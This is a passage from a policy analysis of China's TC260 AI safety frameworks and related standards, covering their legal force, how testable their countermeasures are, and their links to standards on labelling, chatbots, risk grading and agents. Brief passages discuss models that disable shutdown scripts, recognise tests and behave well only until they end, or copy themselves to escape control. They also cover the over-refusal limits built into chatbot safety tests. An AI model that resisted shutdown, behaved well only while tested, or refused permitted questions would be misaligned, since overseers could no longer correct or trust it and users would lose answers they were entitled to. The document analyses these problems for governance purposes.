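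The appendix covers how the hospital manages the agent, while Framework 3.0's risk categories help the hospital look for ways the agent might fail. TC260 groups these failures under identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. For example, the agent could misunderstand an instruction to reduce waiting times and start skipping checks. An attacker could tamper with the drug-interaction database it consults. The agent might also remember a dose from before the patient lost weight. A safety team could turn this list into a complete test plan without much difficulty.

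OhmyNews compares the appendix to a personnel system that covers hiring, delegation, approval and departure, and concludes that China has redefined agents as actors within an organisation instead of tools. The comparison is useful, but the conclusion goes too far, because security teams already give software its own accounts and limit what it can do. The lawyers on Mondaq recommend the same approach for agents, which they group with employees, service accounts and programs that connect to other software.

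### How precise the countermeasures are

Some countermeasures in the frameworks mostly repeat the goal. Others are precise enough to test, meaning that two people could check whether a company had carried them out and agree on the answer.

| Recommendation | Edition | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version | 1.0 | Whether the earlier version runs |
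| Be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident | 1.0 | How long the switch takes in a drill |
| Provide one-click control for extreme situations | 2.0 | Whether the click stops the system while it is working |
| Withdraw an agent's credentials when it retires | 3.0 | Whether the old credentials still work |
| Constantly improve explainability | 1.0 | Very little, without a target |
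| Strengthen assessment of flaws that spread from open models | 2.0 | Whether an assessment took place, but not whether it was good enough |
| Fully consider the security of the supply chain | 1.0 | Whether the company has a document on the subject |

The testable recommendations mostly come from ordinary cybersecurity and operations, where engineers have had decades to work out good practice. In Framework 1.0, for example, TC260 advises users in key sectors to turn on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It is easy to check whether a user has done this. The guidelines for developers are also fairly concrete about procedure. They call for developers to define the aims and scope of a test beforehand and write a detailed report afterwards, but they do not specify what result would be good enough.

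The vague recommendations often concern unsolved research problems. Nobody knows how to make a large model's reasoning fully clear, so TC260 could hardly have set a deadline for doing it. Sheehan and Singer note that the science of measuring AI safety is immature everywhere. But this is a weaker excuse for the advice on open models, which they call unsatisfying. The drafters could have told companies which flaws to look for before building on someone else's model, or when to repeat the check.

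A few of the countermeasures fit their risks poorly. In the table at the end of Framework 1.0, TC260 counters the use of AI for cyberattacks with a mechanism that protects the model from tampering. That may help the model's owner, but it does nothing for the victims of an attacker who uses the model without tampering with it. For disruption to jobs and the social order, TC260 lists filters against discrimination in training data and emergency controls in key sectors. The emergency controls are also the only technical countermeasure listed for AI that copies itself and tries to take power from humans, though such an AI might not be working in a key sector.

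Framework 2.0 handles loss of control better, since a company can build and test a circuit breaker. But the cases in Framework 3.0 show that the test must be demanding. If a model has disabled a shutdown script before, shutting it down while it is cooperating proves little. The tester also needs to find out what happens when the model has a reason to keep working and access to the script.

Deception makes this problem worse, because a model that detects a test can behave well until the test ends. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. A company could therefore follow even well-written countermeasures exactly, pass every check and still release a model that behaves differently in use.

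OhmyNews calls Framework 3.0 a practical manual, compared with the "map" of the first edition. That description fits the agent appendix, where an administrator can carry out many of the recommendations and an auditor can confirm them. It fits less well elsewhere. The technical countermeasures for derivative risks, which include effects on society, the environment and human control, take up about one page in the Chinese version. Page counts are a crude measure, but one page leaves little space for instructions on any of these risks.

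Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a plan to CCTV News in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review them and carry out spot checks. He also said the content of tests should change as the technology does. The arrangement could work well for credentials and backup procedures, but it would be harder to apply where Wang Zhiwei said regular professional testing was still missing, because a company and its inspector might use different tests and reach different results.

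## What "nonbinding" means in Chinese law

The Framework gives regulators no legal authority to carry out the spot checks in Li's plan, so that authority would have to come from elsewhere. Dehao Zhang, a lawyer in Beijing, wrote in DataGuidance that Framework 1.0 was neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. The same is true of Framework 3.0. The National People's Congress did not pass it, the CAC did not issue it as a departmental rule, and SAC did not publish it as a national standard or GB/Z guiding document.

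The Framework therefore creates no duty or penalty, and officials cannot rely on it to demand entry or documents. In Framework 3.0, for example, TC260 asks developers to check a model's safety during training, but an outside evaluator cannot use that request to gain access to a training run, according to Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded Hello China Tech and spoke to The Indian Express in September 2026. Regulators' power to inspect training data and algorithms comes from the Interim Measures, which cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China.

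A nonbinding document stays nonbinding even when its wording is strict. In its interview with Wen Yuheng, CCTV News described Framework 3.0 as drawing "red lines" and specifying prohibited conduct in the use of open-source models, but these prohibitions are only advice because the framework is nonbinding. The recommended standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, also sounds compulsory. Most clauses in its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set out what a provider "shall" do. Because the standard is voluntary, "shall" marks what a company must do if it chooses to claim that it meets the standard.

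### The line in the Standardization Law

China's Standardization Law (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国标准化法*, 2017) distinguishes mandatory standards from voluntary ones. Article 2 gives the basic rule, here in AppInChina's English translation (*Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2017): "Mandatory standards must be implemented. The State encourages adoption of recommended standards."

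Under Article 10, the authorities should make mandatory national standards for technical requirements that protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or that meet the basic needs of economic and social management. Under Article 11, they may make recommended standards to meet general needs, accompany a mandatory standard or guide an industry. Much of the Framework concerns the subjects in Article 10, so the law would allow many mandatory standards on AI.

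Mandatory and recommended standards differ most in what happens to a company that fails to meet them. Article 25 bars companies from producing, selling, importing or providing anything that does not meet a mandatory standard. Under Article 37, regulators handle violations under other statutes, including the Product Quality Law and the consumer protection law, and enter them in the company's credit record. Violations that amount to crimes can also bring criminal liability. Neither article applies to a company merely because it has ignored a recommended standard.

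Some legal scholars think that even a mandatory standard has no binding force of its own. Chen and Liu (2024), in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard*, classify it as technical requirements that companies must follow only because a statute compels them to. Chen (2022), in *作为规范的技术标准及其与法律的关系*, takes a similar position. Sun (2024), in *The Legal Logic and Realization of Technical Standards*, instead treats technical standards as a type of legal norm, noting that officials use them widely in enforcement and courts cite and review them.

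The disagreement could affect the outcome of a case, because a judge should apply a standard if it is law but can depart from it for a good reason if it is only a reference. Chen recommends deferring to standards in most cases, since officials and courts have limited expertise and money, and replacing them when a case offers a better way to establish the facts. This seems the more workable approach for AI, where a test can go out of date within a year. Under this approach, the Framework has legal effect only if a statute, regulator, contract or court gives it that effect.

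### Five ways a voluntary text can gain force

The table separates recommended standards from the Framework, because most of the legal routes are open only to the standards.

| Route | Recommended standards (GB/T) | The Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in a law or rule | Documented for technical standards in general; unconfirmed for GB/T 45654-2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Test in licensing or filing | Documented as a purpose of GB/T 45654-2025 | Unconfirmed |
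| Contract or procurement term | Legal basis documented; use in AI contracts unconfirmed | Possible by agreement; use unconfirmed |
| Company's public declaration | Legal basis documented | Not covered directly |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Court use documented for technical standards in general; unconfirmed for AI | Unconfirmed |

Something described as "unconfirmed" may still have happened, because companies keep most contracts private, and a single clause in a tender or a local court judgment is easy to miss.

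Citation is the most direct way for a nonbinding standard to gain legal force, because a company that fails to meet the detailed requirements of a cited standard breaks the rule that cites it. Li and Cui (2026), in *Theories Interpretation, Operational Mechanisms, and Institutional Prospects of Standards Cited in Regulations*, distinguish direct from indirect citation. They argue that rule-makers should evaluate a standard and settle the legal effect of citing it before they do so, and they find shortcomings in China's current practice.

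Tang and Wu (2026), in *Feasible Connection between National Standards and Novel Laws*, propose a narrower form that they call "limited reference". Their example is GB/T 43697-2024, a recommended standard on classifying and grading data. The standard could fill the gap where a law leaves a new technical term or method open, but only as far as the legal provision needs.

Neither Dehao Zhang nor Poe Zhao mentions a law or rule that cites the Framework. The Interim Measures could not have cited it by name, because the CAC issued them in 2023, before the Framework's first edition. Yearly revisions would also complicate any future citation. Under the drafting convention in GB/T 45654-2025, a reference without a date means the latest edition. If a binding rule cited the Framework that way, TC260 could change companies' legal duties every September without consulting them first. A dated citation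 would avoid this, but the cited edition would soon be out of date.

A standard can also gain force when officials use it to decide whether a service may launch. Under the Interim Measures, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise society must go through a security assessment and a filing procedure. According to its introduction, GB/T 45654-2025 supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation, and it gives officials numerical thresholds for judging safety. A provider should reject a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and at least 90 percent of the model's sampled output should be free of 31 listed risks.

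The Framework would be much harder to use in this way because it has no comparable pass marks. It also goes beyond the present filing system. Zhang thought the registration recommended in Framework 1.0 might apply to high-risk uses in finance, education and health care, whereas the law at the time required it only for services that could influence public opinion.

The parties to a contract can make almost any text binding on each other. A hospital could require its supplier to follow the agent appendix in Framework 3.0 and sue if the supplier left old credentials active. It would have more trouble enforcing a promise to "constantly improve explainability". The law goes further for recommended standards. Article 36 of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家标准管理办法* (2022) encourages their use in government procurement and basic public services. Under Article 511 of the Civil Code,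 if a contract is unclear about quality and the parties cannot settle the point, a recommended national standard applies where no mandatory one exists. A GB/T standard can govern a sale even if neither party mentioned it.

A company can also bind itself by declaring that it follows a standard. Article 27 of the Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards they use, and their products and services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards. A company whose products or services do not meet them is civilly liable under Article 36, but the administrative penalties in Article 37 apply only to mandatory standards.

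These articles do not directly cover a company that announces support for the Framework, because the Framework is not one of the kinds of standard the law recognises. But if the company copied parts of it into an enterprise standard (one a company writes for itself) and published that, the copy would have more legal force than TC260's original. Even without an enterprise standard, a company that falsely claims to follow the Framework might break the general rules on misleading advertising.

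The last route is a lawsuit over harm. Suppose a company retires an agent but no one withdraws its credentials, and the agent keeps sending payments. The victim could cite Framework 3.0 to show that the danger was known and the remedy simple. The company might raise a compliance defence, arguing that it took enough care because it followed the relevant standards. A judge could use the Framework as evidence for either side but would not have to accept it. The publication date would also matter, since a company can hardly be careless for not following advice that TC260 published after the accident.

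### Three firms that ignore the rules

Suppose that three firms each ignore one of the texts and otherwise obey the law.

Suppose Firm A sells AI agents and ignores Framework 3.0, giving its agents no unique identities and never practising shutting them down. No regulator can fine it for disregarding the Framework. If an agent leaks customers' personal data, the firm may be liable under data protection law, as it would have been if TC260 had never published the Framework. Investigators might refer to the Framework in such a case, and large customers might prefer a more careful supplier. Otherwise, Firm A may face no consequences for ignoring it.

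Firm B plans a public chatbot and ignores GB/T 45654-2025. It too faces no penalty for rejecting a voluntary standard as such, and it can try to prove the chatbot's safety with its own tests. But an official with the standard's thresholds at hand will probably ask why the firm used different ones, and an unconvincing answer may delay the launch for months. CSET's editors think it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China, so Firm B might get some leniency.

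Firm B's position also depends on which parts of the standard it ignores. Some clauses repeat existing legal duties, such as respecting intellectual property and following the rules on using personal information, so ignoring them can be illegal whatever the standard's status. If Firm B built the chatbot only for its own staff, the chatbot would normally fall outside the Interim Measures, and the filing problem would not arise.

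If Firm C runs an image generator and ignores GB 45438-2025, the mandatory labelling standard, it may not lawfully provide the service in that form. Anyone can report the firm under Article 35 of the Standardization Law, regulators can act against it, and a person harmed by an unlabelled image may have a civil claim. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law separately requires network products and services to comply with the mandatory requirements of relevant national standards (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026).

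The size of Firm C's penalty is harder to predict, because the Standardization Law sets no fine for this violation. The Product Quality Law does not fit an online service well, so the CAC would more likely act under its own rules on AI content. Recent changes to the Cybersecurity Law raised some fines sharply. According to the Law Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), an ordinary network operator can now be fined up to 2 million yuan, about $286,000, if it neglects its cybersecurity duties with grave results such as a large data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum is 10 million yuan. A missing label alone is much less serious than a large data leak.

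Firm B could lose more money than Firm C, although Firm C has clearly broken the law. Firm C can add labels to its image generator and continue, but if Firm B cannot complete the filing for its chatbot, it will have no public users in China. For a company deciding which texts to follow, the approvals it needs may matter more than whether a standard is formally mandatory.

### Wen Yuheng's yardstick

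Wen, the law scholar, argued in the CCTV interview that the Framework has more influence than its status suggests. He said it is not mandatory, but regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies, so companies should meet it first. In China Daily's English version, he called it a "benchmark" that regulators "may follow". He added that companies could win users' trust by adopting the recommendations.

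Wen could be right even if the Framework has no legal force, because regulators have a lot of discretion. Article 4 of the Interim Measures, for example, requires providers to take "effective measures" to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable. Officials have to decide what counts as effective, and could reasonably start with a list that the CAC helped produce. They also choose which companies to inspect and what to ask them, and a company that has followed the Framework will have answers ready.

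Wen, however, is predicting what regulators will do. He cites no provision requiring them to use the Framework and no case in which they have done so. Article 16 of the Administrative Penalty Law also limits regulators, because only laws, regulations and rules can create administrative penalties. If the CAC punished a company after comparing it with the Framework, it would have to show that the company had breached a separate legal duty, such as the duty to take effective measures. The company could then argue that it had met that duty in another way.

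This protection is real but weaker in practice than on paper. A company that expects to deal with the CAC for years may not want to challenge it over a recommendation that is easy to follow. Wen's claim is therefore believable as advice to companies, especially those with public services that need the regulator's approval. It is much less convincing for a laboratory that trains models but offers no public service, because officials have fewer duties against which to judge the laboratory.

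### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The Framework lacks statutory support, which the revised Cybersecurity Law might seem to provide. The law's AI article, Article 20, took effect on 1 January 2026. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (Jin, 2026) reports that an official from the cyberspace authority's legal bureau said the amendment clarified both support for AI development and safety provisions.

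Article 20 gives tasks to the state, such as strengthening risk assessment, and none to companies. Legislators placed it in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, separate from the operating duties and penalties. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, describes it as mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. This reading is sound, because the article doesn't mention Framework 3.0 or require anything of developers, so a developer could not violate it by ignoring the Framework.

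Article 20 could still matter later, because the cyberspace authorities can point to it when they propose a binding rule on risk assessment, and they could take that rule's content from the Framework. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the amendment as part of a shift away from a single comprehensive AI law, which had stalled, towards a more flexible approach. Zhang had expected legislators to consider Framework 1.0 when they drafted a comprehensive law. If China continues to regulate AI through separate rules and amendments, the Framework's ideas are more likely to become law piecemeal.

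### The American comparison

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework gives organisations a method for identifying and handling their own risks through four tasks: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm, while measuring means testing and tracking the risks. TC260 gives companies more direction by providing a list of risks and countermeasures.

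The publishers' positions differ more than their texts' legal status does. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and does not regulate AI companies. It has no equivalent of the CAC's filing procedure, so a company that ignores its advice does not have to ask a regulator closely connected to NIST for permission to launch a chatbot. NIST also published two drafts for comment in 2022.

American lawmakers can nonetheless give NIST's voluntary guidance legal effect. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, a company can have a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the main framework, or with another recognised framework. China's Framework 3.0 provides no comparable defence, so a company that adopts it depends on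 a regulator or judge choosing to give it credit.

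## How framework text becomes standards and rules

In the simplest account, TC260 names a risk in the Framework, and a standards plan then lists a document to address it. TC260 drafts that document as a practice guide or a standard, and a regulator may then check companies against it. Sheehan and Singer think this process has begun and credit the Framework with a "track record" of driving new standards. The dates support this view best for risk grading. In three other well-documented cases, on content labelling, generative AI services and agents, Chinese officials and engineers were already working on the subject before TC260 published the edition of the Framework that covers it.

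### The standards plan of January 2025

TC260 opened its draft AI Safety Standards System V1.0, a plan for standards, for comment on 26 January 2025, four and a half months after Framework 1.0. Comments closed on 21 February. According to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025), an annex matches the risks in the Framework with standards. It covers three types of inherent risk (from models and algorithms, from data, and from systems) and four types of application risk (network, physical, cognitive and ethical). The plan gives each standard's title, main content, drafting status and the problem it addresses, so a company can check whether a standard on a particular risk is being written.

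According to MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025), TC260 grouped the standards into categories covering foundational standards, security management, key technologies, testing, and particular products and applications.

TC260 can carry out the plan with national standards, technical documents or practice guides. A technical document can serve as a trial version, because TC260 may later turn it into a national standard. At the time of the consultation, TC260 had published twelve recommended standards, one technical document and three practice guides on AI security, and was working on eight more documents, including one mandatory standard. Most of the twelve standards must have predated the Framework, which was less than five months old, because a national standard usually takes more than a year to write.

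Work on the plan began before Framework 1.0 came out. In its report on the Framework's release, SESEC mentions that TC260's secretariat had told a meeting in June 2024, three months earlier, that drafting of the standards system was under way. TC260 was probably writing both documents at once, which would explain why their risk categories fit together so well.

The plan is still useful because it shows gaps and helps TC260 decide which standards to write first. The committee had asked companies which ones they needed most urgently. It is less clear how settled the plan is. In May 2026, Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* described the authorities as still speeding up work on a national system of AI security standards.

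### Telling cause from coincidence

The Framework might prompt TC260 to start work on a standard, speed up work that had already begun, or simply record what TC260's working groups were already doing. Similar wording in the Framework and a standard is poor evidence for any of these, because TC260 writes the Framework and many of the standards, and the same people may have put one idea into both.

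Better evidence comes from when work on the standard began, whether the finished standard cites the Framework, and whether a binding rule or a security incident explains the standard just as well. Dates are limited evidence too, because TC260's staff knew what was in each edition before the public did. A standard that appeared a month before the Framework could still have drawn on its draft, but one that appeared a year before is much less likely to have done so.

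| Case | Earliest sign of the work | Main Framework text | Latest step | Likely role of the Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content labelling | Practice guide, 2023 | 1.0, September 2024 | Mandatory standard in force, September 2025 | Recorded existing work |
| Generative AI services | Preliminary draft, October 2023 | 1.0, September 2024 | Recommended standard in force, November 2025 | Recorded existing work |
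| Risk grading | Call for drafters, September 2025 | 2.0, September 2025 | Public draft, July 2026 | Started it, or TC260 planned both together |
| Agents | Industry initiative, 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 | Mandatory standard due around the end of 2027 | Mostly recorded existing work |

### Content labelling

In Framework 1.0, TC260 recommended rules for labelling AI output, and a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, followed. The standard covers explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which a provider embeds in a file's data. It took effect on 1 September 2025, according to *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a compliance guide by the American company Tech Jacks Solutions. TC260 had released the Framework less than a year earlier, on 9 September 2024. Judged by these dates alone, the Framework looks very effective.

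But TC260 had already published a practice guide on labelling AI-generated content in 2023. In its report on the Framework's release, SESEC listed the labelling method among four standards then out for public comment, so the work was well advanced by September 2024.

The CAC had its own reason to want the standard. Its 2023 Interim Measures already required providers to label generated images and video, but companies also needed to know where to put the labels and what they should look like. The practice guide provided initial guidance, and the mandatory standard later set binding requirements. This sequence began with the Interim Measures, so it would make sense even if TC260 had never written the Framework.

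Sheehan and Singer use labelling as their example of a standard that implements Framework 1.0. This matches the standards plan, in which TC260 lists its standards as ways of addressing the risks the Framework identifies, but it does not show that the Framework caused the standard. TC260 might have sped up the work once labelling was in the plan, but the draft standard was public before the plan was, and no one has pointed to a deadline that TC260 brought forward.

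### Generative AI services

GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard on generative AI services, is even harder to credit to the Framework. The CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023, and TC260 released a preliminary draft of more detailed requirements that October. TC260 published the finished technical document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024 (translated into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). On 17 May, almost four months before Framework 1.0 was released, the committee posted a draft national standard on the same subject, SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024).

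SAMR and SAC published the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The national standard came into force twenty months after the technical document and more than two years after the Interim Measures.

CSET's translation notes identify TC260-003 as the basis for the standard. The standard's reference list includes the Interim Measures, the 2023 labelling guide and three other national standards, but not the Framework. Xi announced the initiative behind Framework 1.0 in October 2023, the same month TC260 released the preliminary draft of TC260-003, so the Framework could hardly have prompted that work.

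The Framework could have influenced the revisions to the standard, because TC260 released it between the draft of May 2024 and the final version. CSET's editors found much more detail in the final version, for example on not using personal information and copyrighted works as training data without permission. But the Interim Measures already dealt with both subjects, which gave the drafters a more direct reason to expand those passages. The drafters also had many views to reconcile, since about forty organisations helped write the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, CNCERT-CC and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

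The other two standards on SESEC's list cover data annotation and training data, and both are companions to GB/T 45654-2025. CSET's notes on SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* date the final version of the training data standard to April 2025 as well. Tech Jacks Solutions says that four standards define compliance for generative AI, one mandatory and three recommended, and that all four took effect in 2025. These seem to be the four on SESEC's list. Much of the Framework's apparent success in its first year therefore consists of standards that were already in draft around the time it appeared.

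### What GB/T 45654 adds to framework language

Whatever its origin, the standard adds much of the detail needed to act on a named risk. In Framework 1.0, TC260 recommends filtering training data to prevent discrimination. In GB/T 45654-2025, SAMR and SAC divide discrimination into nine kinds, including by gender, age, region and health. For each kind, a provider should have at least 100 keywords for finding bad content and at least 50 questions for testing the model, and the standard sets a pass mark for the answers.

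| What the provider checks | Minimum test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A data source | Random samples before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video, where used | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |
| Model output | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in each test |
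| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The limits of 5 percent for data sources and 90 percent for output are in the main text of the standard. The other figures come from an appendix headed "for reference", so they have a weaker status even for a company that chooses to follow the standard.

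The standard lists 31 risks that acceptable output must avoid. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, and include inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading false and harmful information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

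Providers should also maintain a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, revised weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing output, revised monthly. Other requirements apply to the product. For instance, if a menu lets users stop the company from training on what they type, the setting should be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

A cautious company could pass the first of the two refusal tests by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political, so the second includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs that the model should answer. A model fails if it refuses more than 15 out of 300. The Framework gives developers no equally precise way to balance caution against usefulness.

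Exact numbers also have weaknesses. The 90 percent mark applies to all the questions together, so a model can fail every question on one risk and still pass. In a bank of 2,000 questions, one risk may account for only 50, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 but answered everything else acceptably would score 97.5 percent. A model can also pass by chance. If 89 percent of its answers are acceptable overall, it will reach 90 percent on about one in six tests of 1,000 questions, so a company willing to repeat the test could probably pass eventually.

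The standard is also much narrower than the Framework. Its 31 risks include neither help with weapon design nor models that copy themselves or escape human control, although TC260 included both subjects in Framework 1.0. The drafters were adding detail to rules on services for the public, and Sheehan and Singer consider control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. A chatbot can pass every test in GB/T 45654-2025 without anyone checking it for the extreme risks that drew attention abroad to the Framework's later editions.

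### Risk grading

The three-factor grading method comes closest to passing directly from a framework into a standard. TC260 published it in Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and invited organisations to help write a formal standard ten days later. By 31 March 2026, the AI security working group had a text listed as a draft for comment (SESEC, 2026). The public draft followed on 15 July 2026, ten months after Framework 2.0. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* sets out the steps for classifying an AI application (Mok, 2026).

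Ten days is too short for TC260 to have noticed interest in the Framework, decided that a standard was needed and prepared a call for drafters. The committee most likely planned the Framework and the standard together. In that case, the Framework introduced a method that TC260 already intended to develop into a standard. The link is still stronger than in the labelling case, because the Framework contained an early public version of the method before formal drafting began.

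The standard is not yet final, and its comment deadline is uncertain. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* (2026) both give 13 September 2027. China Briefing calls this fourteen-month window unusually long and suggests that TC260 expects a lot of input from industry. An error in the year seems more likely, because 15 July to 13 September 2026 is exactly sixty days, a much more normal length for a consultation.

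If the deadline was in 2026, comments closed the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, and the drafters should now be revising the text. If it really is in 2027, companies will not have a final standard until at least two years after Framework 2.0. Sector regulators may also wait for it, since few would want to base a scheme on a draft that could change.

The draft standard may also have influenced the Framework. If the draft already used the five levels that OhmyNews described as new in Framework 3.0, TC260 probably copied them from the draft into the Framework two months later. An idea could then have gone from Framework 2.0 to the drafting group and back into Framework 3.0 in a year.

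### Agents

AI agents are the most complicated case, because several bodies have been working on them for different reasons. One group wanted agents from different companies to be able to work together. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Ma, 2026) traces this work to the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where the China Electronics Standardization Institute and more than 80 organisations launched an initiative on shared protocols for agents. In December 2025, Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom were among the first organisations approved to try the protocols.

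The result was GB/Z 185-2026, a set of guiding technical documents. There are eight according to Ma's headline, but the article lists seven subjects: overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents are described, find each other, interact and use tools. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that the aim is to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. The series title begins with "Artificial intelligence" instead of "Cybersecurity technology", TC260's usual opening for standards on AI security. This suggests the documents came from another committee and were never part of the Framework's route into standards.

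Security incidents gave regulators a separate reason to act. In spring 2026, Chinese authorities issued repeated warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Xinhua reports that a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities related to it between 14 and 28 April. Another state centre found Trojan viruses in many fake add-ons for the program.

The joint policy on agents from the CAC and two ministries followed on 8 May. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a tiered system in which high-risk sectors such as healthcare would face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors would regulate themselves. The policy also sets a goal of 70 percent agent adoption across major industries by 2027, so safety was only part of its purpose. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*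 adds a strategic motive. Just over two weeks before the policy, Chinese authorities had blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus.

The policy's Chinese title, as Ma gives it, means "implementation opinions". Chinese ministries normally use that name for policy documents, so they will need other instruments to make the filing and recall requirements binding. One such instrument is the planned mandatory standard on agents.

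TC260 had started on that standard before the policy appeared. Its agenda for 31 March, more than five weeks earlier, included a draft standard called "General Security Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Agent Application". The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) uses the same English title and formally approved the project on 27 June, about three months after TC260's working group already had a draft.

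SAC's notice covers 29 planned mandatory standards, most of them for ordinary products such as heated cigarettes, farm trailers and electric wheelchairs. The agent standard is first on the list and has the longest schedule, 18 months, so it would be due at the end of 2027. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT-CC are drafting it with China Mobile. It is the only standard in the notice for which SAC ordered an English version. The Standard (2026) reports that Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the world's first mandatory standard of its kind.

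TC260 has been filling the gap with practice guides. On 1 July it issued the guide on deploying and using agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). From 29 July to 12 August it took comments on a draft about how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026). MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) reports that the draft covers identity checks, access control and secure communication. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that on 18 September TC260 opened a consultation on a third guide, about developing agents securely.

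Framework 3.0 came out on 14 September, after all of this except the last guide. Its advice on agents' identities and permissions was similar to advice TC260 had released for comment almost seven weeks earlier. The guide on development came out only four days after the Framework, so its drafters must have been working on it in parallel. The earlier editions may have had some effect, since Framework 2.0 already included material on agents. But OpenClaw, the industry's protocols and the policy of May 2026 explain the timing much better than anything TC260 published in 2025.

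The May policy, by contrast, may well have sped up some of the work. It called for progress on key standards, including those for connecting agents, and GB/Z 185-2026 was out by 26 June, seven weeks later. The SAC notice on the mandatory standard came the next day. Both projects predated the policy, but a joint order from three powerful bodies is a good reason to finish a draft or approve a project quickly. The Framework carries no such order, which limits how much it can speed up work outside TC260.

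### When guidance repeats the law

Binding rules can also shape guidance. On 19 May 2026, TC260 published a technical document, *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (TC260-005), which covers personal information, automated decisions, content labelling, algorithms and intellectual property. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), the document brings together existing law and common industry practice without creating new rules. It is meant mainly for companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, which may not have a lawyer to find these duties in several statutes.

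Some of its contents resemble earlier guidance and rules. In its official explanation, TC260 (2026) lists nine principles, including respect for privacy, "agile co-governance" and keeping control with humans. TC260 advises service providers to guarantee the right to opt out and have emergency measures ready, much as the science ministry's ethics committee recommended in 2021. Companies already had a mandatory labelling standard to follow when TC260 published its advice.

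Some of the advice in TC260-005 goes beyond summarizing the law. *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports its advice that users should treat AI as "a tool to assist real life" and avoid replacing personal relationships with it. This would be hard to enforce against individual users. But only a month earlier, the CAC and other ministries had issued binding measures regulating the companies that make human-like AI services. TC260 was advising the users of these services on how to protect themselves.

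The same measures may be the source of the idea of regulatory sandboxes in Framework 3.0. According to Xinhua, the ministries used the measures to propose a sandbox platform for testing AI services, which was the first time China had set out the concept of sandbox governance. Regulatory sandboxes then appeared in the Framework in September. This timing is consistent with the measures having influenced the Framework, although both could have come from earlier discussions inside the CAC.

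TC260-005 might become a national standard, as TC260-003 did. This would change little for the parts that restate existing law, because companies already have to obey them.

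## Whether companies and regulators act on the guidance

A company has to deal with the CAC before it can launch a chatbot for the Chinese public. The launch depends on the result, so the company has a strong reason to follow a voluntary standard. But no official has to approve how it handles the most severe risks in the Framework. The evidence on how companies handle those risks comes from published test results, company policies and a few delayed releases, and most of it dates from 2026.

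### Filing a public service

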